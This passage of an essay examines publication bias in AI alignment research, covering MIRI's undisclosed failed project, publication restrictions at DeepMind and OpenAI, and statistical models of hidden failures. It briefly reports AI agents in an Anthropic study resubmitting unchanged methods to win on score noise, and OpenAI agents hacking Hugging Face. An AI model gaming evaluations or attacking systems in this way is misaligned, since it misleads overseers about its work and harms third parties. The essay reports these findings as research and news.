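MIRI's main worry about publishing was that its ideas might help people build more powerful AI. Soares compared two kinds of discovery MIRI might make. One is like interval arithmetic, which calculates with a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. It guards against rounding errors but makes nothing faster, so MIRI could safely publish a discovery like it. The other is like probability theory, which cannot recognise a cat by itself, but which the people who developed machine learning relied on heavily. A discovery of that kind might speed up AI development years later, and MIRI did not think it could tell in advance which kind it would make.

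MIRI's other reasons for keeping research private were more practical. Explaining half-formed ideas takes time, and few outsiders would have found them useful. Its researchers also reported avoiding some lines of thought when they might have to publish the results, and thinking more freely in meetings that everyone had agreed to keep private.

MIRI expected its closed-research policy to have substantial drawbacks. Recruiting would be harder, outside scientists would give less feedback, and donors would struggle to judge whether the work deserved support. Other researchers might also waste effort rediscovering unpublished results. MIRI still expected the policy to speed up its research overall.

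### A failure without details

Two years later, in MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". He meant that neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, another of its leaders, had enough hope in the project to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether they had carried it out badly, the problem was too hard, or the underlying theory was wrong. They were also moving too slowly, given how soon they thought someone might build AI with general human-level abilities.

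Some staff left, some tried to rescue the project, and others moved to different experiments. Soares and many of his colleagues still had some hope for the theory.

MIRI's researchers believed in the approach and had the money to pursue it, but they lost confidence after about three years of work. Their experience suggests that other groups trying to replace gradient descent with something more transparent would find it difficult.

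MIRI did not release the information they would need to decide how much more pessimistic to become. Suppose a group gives the underlying theory a 30% chance of being right. If it thinks MIRI would have succeeded by 2020 nine times out of ten with a correct theory, and never with a wrong one, the failure should lower its estimate to about 4%. If it thinks MIRI would have succeeded only three times out of ten with a correct theory, its estimate should fall only to about 23%. The group would need to know what MIRI had built, and how well, to choose between these figures.

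Another research group would also need to know whether its own idea resembled MIRI's. "New foundations for optimisation" could describe hundreds of algorithms, and a group working on one of them could not tell whether MIRI had already tried it. Google DeepMind's team also did not establish the cause of its sparse autoencoder result, but it described the experiment well enough for others to investigate.

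The cost of the failed project is unclear too. MIRI expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, but this included its other research and the cost of moving staff during the pandemic. By December it had received $4.38 million that year from Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, and about $2 million from others. Unless MIRI briefed them privately, these donors had little way to check on the main project they were funding.

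MIRI kept publishing other work throughout, including new mathematical models of agents and of reasoning under uncertainty, but warned readers that this work was not representative of its research as a whole. Someone who judged MIRI by its publications would have seen a productive theory group and missed the failure of its largest project.

### Could a failed experiment be dangerous?

The argument from danger applies to failures as well as successes. Suppose researchers invent a training method meant to make networks easier to understand, but the networks turn out just as opaque and learn in half the time. This negative result for alignment would be valuable to anyone who only wants a more powerful model. Even a report of a complete failure can save a competitor the money it would have spent trying the method.

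Some alignment researchers would apply this argument to almost all research on AI. They think the outcome depends on whether anyone learns to align a superintelligent system before someone builds one. Far more people and money are going into building one, so they expect a typical published finding to help the builders more than it helps alignment. They consider even small contributions harmful, because the total risk comes from many of them. They would share research only with trusted colleagues, or not at all, and they accept that this would slow alignment research too.

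If the typical finding advances AI capabilities more than alignment, showing that it also helps alignment doesn't justify publishing it. But that premise is hard to test. Critics reply that new ideas rarely make AI much more powerful, that researchers already have more ideas than they can try, and that most researchers ignore a new idea until they see strong evidence that it works.

This reply is less convincing for negative results. If evidence about which ideas work is scarcer than ideas, a careful report of failure is more useful than another untested proposal, including to people building dangerous systems. The critics make a better point about newcomers, who seldom hear about the many clever machine learning ideas that failed, and so may overestimate their own ideas and worry too much about the danger of publishing them.

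Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the work. MIRI's leaders could not tell whether their theory or their execution had failed, and another group might have helped them find out. Parrish and colleagues published the set-up of their early debate experiments, so other researchers could work out why those had failed. If nobody can examine MIRI's attempt, someone may repeat its mistakes, or abandon a good theory because MIRI implemented it badly.

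MIRI could have released more about the project without releasing its algorithms, such as how many people worked on it, whether they got a working program, what tests they ran and what result would have persuaded them to continue. None of this would have given another developer a new technique. MIRI had also left open the option of sharing findings with selected groups, who could have checked them without full publication. Scher's proposed registry of safety experiments would require the same decision about how much to reveal.

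The case for keeping the technical details private may also have weakened. MIRI argued in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to human-level AI, MIRI's discoveries were less likely to affect how people built such systems. Deep learning has advanced a great deal since then, so publishing an abandoned alternative is probably less dangerous now, though someone could still find a use for part of it.

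### Publication rules at Google DeepMind

AI companies also have to protect their products and their reputations. In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025), the newspaper's sources were seven current and former DeepMind scientists.

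*Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) describes a tougher internal review and a six-month embargo on some strategically sensitive generative AI papers, meant to stop competitors from benefiting. The company blocked some other papers entirely, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. A current researcher quoted in Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* could not imagine the company now releasing the paper on the Transformer, the Google design on which most language models depend.

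DeepMind responded that it was still committed to publishing research and was updating its policies so its teams could keep contributing to the wider field.

A commercial embargo mainly hides techniques that work, since competitors would want to copy those. So it can make the published literature too pessimistic about some methods. The six-month limit also fits a commercial motive better than a safety one. A technique loses much of its commercial value once competitors catch up, whereas MIRI thought dangerous ideas might need to be withheld for a very long time.

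Withholding research to protect a reputation hides failures. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* reports that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work showing Google's own models performing worse. If that is accurate, it is a clear case of publication bias. The researchers said that DeepMind also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, perhaps to avoid a public quarrel.

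DeepMind confirmed that it was changing its policies, but the claims about particular kinds of paper come from current and former staff. The press accounts do not identify the withheld papers, so outsiders cannot check why the company withheld them. The rules did not block every unfavourable result. DeepMind's interpretability team had published its report on sparse autoencoders only weeks earlier, though that report criticised a research method rather than a product.

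MIRI had expected its own policy to make it harder to keep researchers, and DeepMind may have had the same problem after tightening its rules. Zeki Data, a company that tracks where AI researchers work, told Nolan that the rules may have made DeepMind less attractive to them. Competitors were also offering researchers very large sums, so it is difficult to tell how much the rules mattered.

### Unwelcome findings at OpenAI

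A 2025 dispute at OpenAI concerned research on the harm AI might do to the economy, such as the jobs it might replace. *WIRED* reported that the company had become more guarded about publishing this research. Landymore writes in *Closed Book* that, according to four of *WIRED*'s sources, at least two members of the economic research team had left in frustration.

One of them, Tom Cunningham, left in September 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* quotes a farewell message in which he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm". OpenAI replied that it had only expanded the team's scope, according to CleanTechnica's *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025).

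A company has a similar reason to dislike a finding that AI destroys jobs, though this is not a negative result about a method. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that the same team had recently reported that AI could save the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. Publishing a favourable finding doesn't show that OpenAI suppressed unfavourable ones. Showing that would require comparing the studies it approved with those it refused.

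Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, complained publicly about its publishing constraints when he left in 2024, writing that so many people reviewed the company's output that he found it hard to publish on every topic that mattered to him. His named, first-hand account is stronger evidence than an anonymous one, but it concerns which topics he could write about. He did not say that OpenAI had blocked publication of a failed experiment.

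### What staff can tell outsiders

Employees sometimes discuss unpublished failures with researchers elsewhere, so rules about outside contact matter too. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate a July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face. OpenAI had let METR, a nonprofit that studies the risk of people losing control of AI, examine its internal records of the attack.

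OpenAI suspected the three of leaking information about the design of its models, according to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. They deny sharing anything confidential. In KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni and Korbak say OpenAI objected to their contact with outside safety groups, while Wang says it told her it had fired her for accessing an executive's email.

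Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints a statement in which OpenAI says it fired the three safety researchers for mishandling sensitive information, not for raising concerns. OpenAI also promises to bring in outside assessors.

Both sides agree that the firings happened, but outsiders cannot yet tell whose explanation is right. Korbak says that former colleagues are now afraid to talk to third parties. If so, they will be less likely to tell outsiders about failures informally, whatever OpenAI intended. None of the three has publicly accused OpenAI of suppressing a particular failed experiment.

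Some British employees of Google DeepMind found that their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that on 30 October 2026 an executive told staff that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google has removed the lifelong restriction for new employees but has not changed existing contracts. In NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*, Google says it has always encouraged open discussion of safety.

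British law overrides such a clause when a worker reveals certain kinds of wrongdoing or danger in the public interest. Reporting an ordinary failed experiment would probably not qualify. A former employee who wanted to write that a DeepMind safety method hadn't worked might therefore have to rely on Google's promise.

### An unknown number of failures

The number of failed alignment projects inside AI companies is unknown. None of these reports identifies a failed project that a company deliberately concealed, or a paper that a company withheld because it was dangerous. Many failures probably remain private, as they did among the TESS researchers, but the number cannot be estimated from that comparison.

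Companies could make the number public by disclosing, each year:

- how many alignment projects they started, counting every project that took more than, say, a month of one researcher's time
- how many of these they published, continued, abandoned, or finished without publishing
- how many of the finished and abandoned projects had tested a method against a baseline, and how many of those methods had lost
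- how many papers their internal reviewers approved, delayed or refused, with the reasons and whether the results were favourable

Figures on refused papers alone would not be enough, because a company's reviewers never see projects that nobody writes up. The count has to include each project from the time it starts.

Someone outside the company would also need to check the figures, because a company could leave out failures by calling them preliminary work. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic has agreed to give METR's staff "employee-like access" to its systems, though its employees may not share model designs. An auditor could count abandoned projects without seeing those designs. The auditor would need the right to publish the totals without the company's approval, since OpenAI redacted some findings from a similar pilot, according to METR.

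Publishing the total number of failures would not reveal any technique, so neither commercial secrecy nor the danger of helping other developers is a good reason to withhold it. Companies might still worry about their reputations, because one that reported forty failures could look worse than a competitor that reported none. They would have less reason to worry if every company had to publish its total.

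## How missing failures change the ranking of research agendas

Funders, students and laboratories choose between research agendas partly by how often each one seems to succeed. If researchers in one agenda report their failures and researchers in another don't, the worse agenda can look better. A count of abandoned projects would therefore be useful even to people who never learn what the projects were.

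### Two imaginary agendas

Suppose that a share *t* of the attempts in an agenda succeed, and that researchers report each success with probability *s* and each failure with probability *f*. The success rate that a reader sees is then

*ts* / (*ts* + (1 − *t*)*f*)

The table applies this formula to two agendas. The numbers are illustrative, not estimates for any real field.

| | Agenda A | Agenda B |
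|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 100 | 100 |
| Successes | 20 | 50 |
| Share of successes reported | 90% | 90% |
| Share of failures reported | 10% | 90% |
| Reported successes | 18 | 45 |
| Reported failures | 8 | 45 |
| Visible success rate | 69% | 50% |

Agenda B succeeds two and a half times as often as agenda A, but someone who relied on the published record would prefer A, because B's researchers report their failures and A's hide nine in ten. If B's researchers hid the same share, their visible success rate would rise from 50% to 90%. A funder who trusted the record and paid for 100 more attempts in A could expect 20 successes, compared with 50 for the same money in B.

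The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

visible odds of success = true odds × *s*/*f*

A's true odds of success are 1 to 4. Its researchers are nine times as likely to report a success as a failure, so its visible odds are 9 to 4. If this ratio, *s*/*f*, were the same in every agenda, all of them would look better than they are, but their order would not change. The order changes only when the ratios differ by a larger factor than the true odds do. B's true odds are four times A's, so A ranks above B once A's researchers report fewer than 22.5% of their failures.

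In the TESS archive of survey experiments, positive results were about three times as likely to be published as negative ones. Nissen, Magidson and colleagues (2016), in *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts*, cite figures from medicine that imply a higher ratio. Of 74 antidepressant studies registered with the US Food and Drug Administration, 38 were positive and 24 negative. Journals published 37 of the positive studies but only three of the negative ones as negative, which makes the ratio about eight. They published another five negative studies as if they were positive. A reader of the journals would therefore have counted 42 successes and three failures, a success rate of 93%, when the true rate among those 62 studies was 61%.

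Nobody can calculate the ratio for machine learning without a similar register, but it probably varies a lot between alignment groups. Google DeepMind's interpretability team posted its disappointing results in detail, while MIRI announced that its largest project had failed and kept the details private.

### Silence as evidence

If a reader knows that a group tried a project, hearing nothing since can be evidence about whether it succeeded. In Agenda A, a failed project has a 90% chance of going unreported and a successful one has a 10% chance, so silence favours failure by 9 to 1. Combined with A's starting odds of success of 1 to 4, this leaves about a 3% chance that the project succeeded. In Agenda B, successes and failures are equally likely to go unreported, so silence is no evidence either way.

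This only works if the reader knows that the group tried. A group that never started also reports nothing, and without a list of attempts, readers can't distinguish it from a group that failed. With a list, researchers would not even need to write up their failures. If a reader knew that Agenda A had 100 attempts, found 18 reported successes, and assumed that researchers report about 90% of successes, they would correctly estimate that 20 attempts had succeeded. This makes project registries and yearly totals from companies valuable, even if they don't explain why anything failed.

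The reason a project has reported no results also matters. The project may still be running, or a company may be hiding a technique because it works. If a company reports 20% of its successes and 50% of its failures, then 80% of its successes and 50% of its failures go unreported, so its silence about a project is evidence of success, by a ratio of 8 to 5.

### The best of twenty variants

Selection also happens within a project. Suppose a researcher tries 20 equally good variants of a method, and each score contains some random error. The highest of the 20 scores will be, on average, about 1.87 standard deviations above their mean. If scores vary across random seeds with a standard deviation of half a point, the best-scoring variant will appear almost a full point better than it is.

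Usually some variants really are better than others. If their true quality varies with standard deviation τ and the measurement error has standard deviation σ, and both follow a bell curve, the share of the winner's lead that is real is on average

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the two are equal, half of the lead is real. The researcher can check how much of the lead is real by rerunning the winner with new seeds on data that wasn't used to choose it, much as Musgrave and colleagues did for metric learning.

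Reporting only the best variant also makes failures look like successes. If each of 20 useless variants has a 5% chance of a significant result, and the results are independent, the chance that at least one will look significant is 64%. In Agenda A, about 51 of the 80 failed projects would then report a spurious success, raising the visible success rate to 96%. The effect is smaller in practice, because variants tested on the same data tend to succeed or fail together.

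### 1,601 automated attempts

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes a large-scale search of this kind at Anthropic. AI agents looked for training methods that would reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user instead of telling the truth). For each behaviour, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent proposed a method, trained a small model with it for about 30 minutes, and received a score. The score measured how much of the gap between the untrained model and a perfect result the method had closed. It was averaged over several benchmarks in a way that gave a method zero if it failed to improve even one of them.

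The agents proposed 1,601 methods. Before each training run, the agent had to write a short paper describing the method, and the system froze that text before any result existed. The full set of papers and scores provides the list of attempts that is missing almost everywhere else.

Chen and colleagues plot the methods' scores in order, which is far more than most papers show, but their main text gives no total for the failures. They give more complete counts for some additional experiments. In one, agents proposed 1,188 methods for resisting jailbreaks and scored 453, of which 405 passed checks for lost abilities and for refusals of harmless requests. In two runs on larger models, each a week long, 267 of 340 and 137 of 227 scored submissions passed similar checks. A method could pass without making the model any safer, so these are not success rates.

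Chen and colleagues warn that the winning method's score for each behaviour is biased upwards because the method was the best of roughly 150. Anthropic's own summary of the study says that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap on deception and human researchers closed 20%. The humans submitted 30 ideas across seven behaviours, about four for each, and could not revise them after seeing a score. If all the methods had been equally good and equally noisy, the best of 150 would have scored about 2.6 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of four about 1.0.

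Luck doesn't explain the whole improvement. For all ten behaviours, the top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a benchmark that the agents never saw. But the ranking among the better methods may mean little. For two behaviours, Chen and colleagues took four methods from different places in the ranking and tested them in simulated conversations, using a separate tool that no agent had optimised against. Lower scores are safer:

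| Method | Deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| About the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

The top-ranked method did no better on deception than one from the middle of the ranking. Much of its lead may have been noise, but the benchmarks may also stop measuring anything useful above a certain score, or these small models may not be able to get much safer. The method near the bottom had a positive benchmark score but still made the model more deceptive, so even a complete list of attempts needs a good definition of failure.

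Selection can also favour methods that suit one particular test. When a team of agents optimised against a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 71% of the gap on that benchmark, but only 2% and −12% on the other two benchmarks in the usual set. Rerunning the first benchmark with new random seeds would not have exposed this, because the improvement there was probably real.

Some agents tried to exploit the noise. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of these the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. One such resubmission reached the top three on its leaderboard.

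Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid their human researchers. When attempts are this cheap, a team can make many of them, so a single success is weak evidence for an agenda. If only one method in 50 works, a team that tries 150 independent methods has a 95% chance of finding at least one that works. A team that publishes only its successful method will then seem to succeed in almost any agenda, so readers also need to know how many methods it tried.

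### How a false claim becomes an accepted fact

Researchers seldom keep testing a claim that nearly everyone in their field believes. Nissen and colleagues modeled how a false claim can become that widely believed.

In the model, researchers repeatedly test a single claim. A false claim produces a positive result with probability α, and a true claim produces a negative result with probability β. Researchers publish all the positive results but only some of the negative ones. After each publication, readers update their belief by Bayes' rule, without accounting for unpublished results. Testing stops when belief in the claim rises above an upper limit, such as 99.9%, or falls below a matching lower limit.

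With α at 5% and β at 20%, each published positive result multiplies the odds in favour of the claim by 0.8/0.05, or 16. Each published negative result divides them by 0.95/0.2, or 4.75. If the claim is false and researchers run 100 experiments, about five come out positive and 95 negative. If they publish all the positive results but only 5% of the negative ones, readers see about five papers on each side. Together these papers multiply the odds by more than 400, even though half of them are negative, because readers believe that a false claim would hardly ever produce a positive result.

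By this arithmetic, the average paper about a false claim makes readers more confident in the claim unless researchers publish more than about 9% of their negative results. Even above 9%, a few early false positives can get the claim accepted. Nissen and colleagues found that with these error rates, many false claims became accepted facts when researchers published fewer than 20% to 30% of their negative results, depending on how much evidence readers required. True claims were almost always accepted, so publication bias in this model mainly makes readers too credulous.

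Requiring more evidence before accepting a claim doesn't correct for missing negative results. If the average paper misleads readers, reading more papers only makes them more certain of the mistake. When the false positive rate (α) was 25% and researchers published fewer than about 30% of negative results, requiring more evidence increased the chance of accepting a false claim.

When researchers try many variants, they must publish a larger share of their negative results to keep the average paper from misleading readers. Nissen and colleagues also considered a field in which readers think α is 5% but it is really 25%, roughly the result of six independent tries at 5% each. The required share then rises from 9% to about 59%.

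In the most optimistic version of the model, negative results become easier to publish as belief in the claim grows. This greatly reduced the number of false claims that became accepted, even when negative results about doubtful claims remained hard to publish. That is a good argument for the NeurIPS rule that a negative result should contradict a popular belief. Much of the case against sparse autoencoders appeared once they were popular, as this version would predict. But the rule doesn't help compare two agendas that are both too new to have attracted believers.

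The model leaves out some things that would help a real field avoid or correct false claims. Researchers may lose interest in a false claim before it becomes accepted, or demand less evidence to reject a claim than to accept it. An accepted false claim may also conflict with other findings, which gives people a reason to test it again.

Researchers disagree about whether publishing everything would be best. According to Nissen and colleagues, McElreath and Smaldino modelled scientists who test many hypotheses and found that selective publication sometimes has advantages, such as leaving readers less to search through. Nissen and colleagues doubt most of the other advantages, because readers in that model judge a hypothesis only by the number of positive results minus the number of negative ones. In the model, three positive results and four negative ones count the same as a single negative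 result, since both total −1. But where false positives are very rare and false negatives common, the seven results are strong evidence for the hypothesis, while the single negative result is weak evidence against it.

An agenda's visible success rate is a crude measure of its value, because one method that reliably detected deception in language models could justify the agenda even if everything else in it had failed.

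### When competitors gain from sharing failures

How much researchers choose to report depends on what their competitors might do with the information. In *Negative results in science* (2022), Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti model two players competing to invest first in the same risky project. Each receives independent evidence about whether the project is good.

If this evidence is private, a player about to invest has to consider that a rival who hasn't invested may have received bad news and given up. For example, suppose the project has an even chance of being good, and the rival would have invested by now with probability 60% if it were good and 20% if it were bad. If the rival hasn't invested, the chance that the project is good falls to one in three. The player may win the race because the rival knew better, a risk economists call the winner's curse. Players respond by gathering more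 evidence and investing later.

In this model, secrecy makes the players more careful, so a planner who mainly wants to prevent bad investments may prefer it. The 2021 version of *Negative results in science* adds that racing removes the expected profit from investing, whether or not the evidence is public. Karl and colleagues found support in this version for publishing failures when competition is mild. A team that can still benefit from finishing second loses less by warning its rival. Bobtcheff and colleagues conclude that policymakers should first reduce winner-takes-all competition and regulate openness only once competition is mild enough.

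A later revision, *Information disclosure in preemption races* by Bobtcheff, Levy and Mariotti, casts more doubt on general rules for openness. When the firms are alike and the winner takes everything, the amount they disclose does not affect welfare. When they disclose different amounts, policies that push all of them to disclose more can backfire, especially if competition is severe. A moderate subsidy for disclosure works best, because it leads the firms to adopt different disclosure policies.

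This is a reason for caution about requiring every AI company to publish detailed accounts of its failures. It is a weaker objection to requiring only a yearly count of abandoned alignment projects. Alignment is also probably less of a winner-takes-all race than developing more powerful models, since several companies can use the same safety method. Scher's *Quick thoughts on a database for pre-registering empirical AI safety experiments* suggests small grants for writing up failures, which are closer to the subsidy in the model than to a universal requirement.

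Some evidence suggests that competition affects what researchers report. The blog post *Negative Backwaters* describes a study that found more positive results in papers from US states where researchers published more per head, whatever the discipline. Competitive places may also attract researchers who choose better hypotheses, so the pattern doesn't show that anyone hid failures.

### Word of mouth, related attempts and botched experiments

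Researchers hear about many unpublished failures. If specialists learn of half the failures in Agenda A from colleagues and online forums, they see 18 successes and 40 failures. That 31% success rate is low enough for them to rank A below B. A newcomer or funder who has only the published record still sees 69%. Informal reporting therefore corrects the ranking mainly for people with the best contacts and does little for those who most need a guide to the field.

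Chen and colleagues' agents had a shared forum where they could read about one another's results. When the researchers removed the forum in a test on sycophancy, the best score fell from 23% of the gap to 17%. This is only weak evidence for the value of sharing failures, because each condition had a single run, repeated runs differed by more than those 6 points, and the forum also contained the code of successful methods.

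A second problem for the model is that it treats attempts as independent. In the sycophancy runs, 98% of the methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach that was already prominent in the literature. If every pair of outcomes has correlation *r*, *n* attempts give about as much information about the success rate as

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. With *r* at 0.5, 150 attempts are worth about two. This makes any success rate less certain, but it doesn't remove the bias, because researchers can still report their successes and withhold their failures. It also means that a long list of failures may be one failure repeated many times.

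Botched experiments, one reason Scher has doubts about a registry, are harder to deal with. Suppose all 72 unreported failures in Agenda A came from faulty code or bad settings. Of the 28 sound attempts left, 20 succeeded, so the true success rate would be 71%, close to the visible rate of 69%. Publishing the 72 failures would then have made the record less accurate.

Some file drawers probably are like this, though the TESS archive, whose studies were reviewed, was not. For machine learning, the question is what share of the hidden failures were fair tests. Counting abandoned projects isn't enough to determine that, but a short note on each one could help if it recorded how long the work went on, whether the code reproduced a known result, and whether the researchers blamed the idea or their own execution.

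A competent experiment can mislead as well, as the early null results on debate did.

### What an agenda survey would have to record

A survey of alignment agendas could supply the numbers for the model if it covered the projects that groups had dropped as well as those they had published. Readers can't estimate *f* from lists of active projects and papers.

The estimated success rate of sparse autoencoders depends heavily on how much more likely successes are to appear than failures. Kantamneni and colleagues counted three practical successes and two failures, a visible success rate of 60%. If successes were three times as likely to appear as failures, as in the TESS archive, the true rate would be 33%. If they were ten times as likely, the low end of Briggs and colleagues' estimate for political science, it would be 13%. Five papers are too few for a serious estimate, but a funder might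 well support an approach that works 60% of the time and drop one that works 13% of the time.
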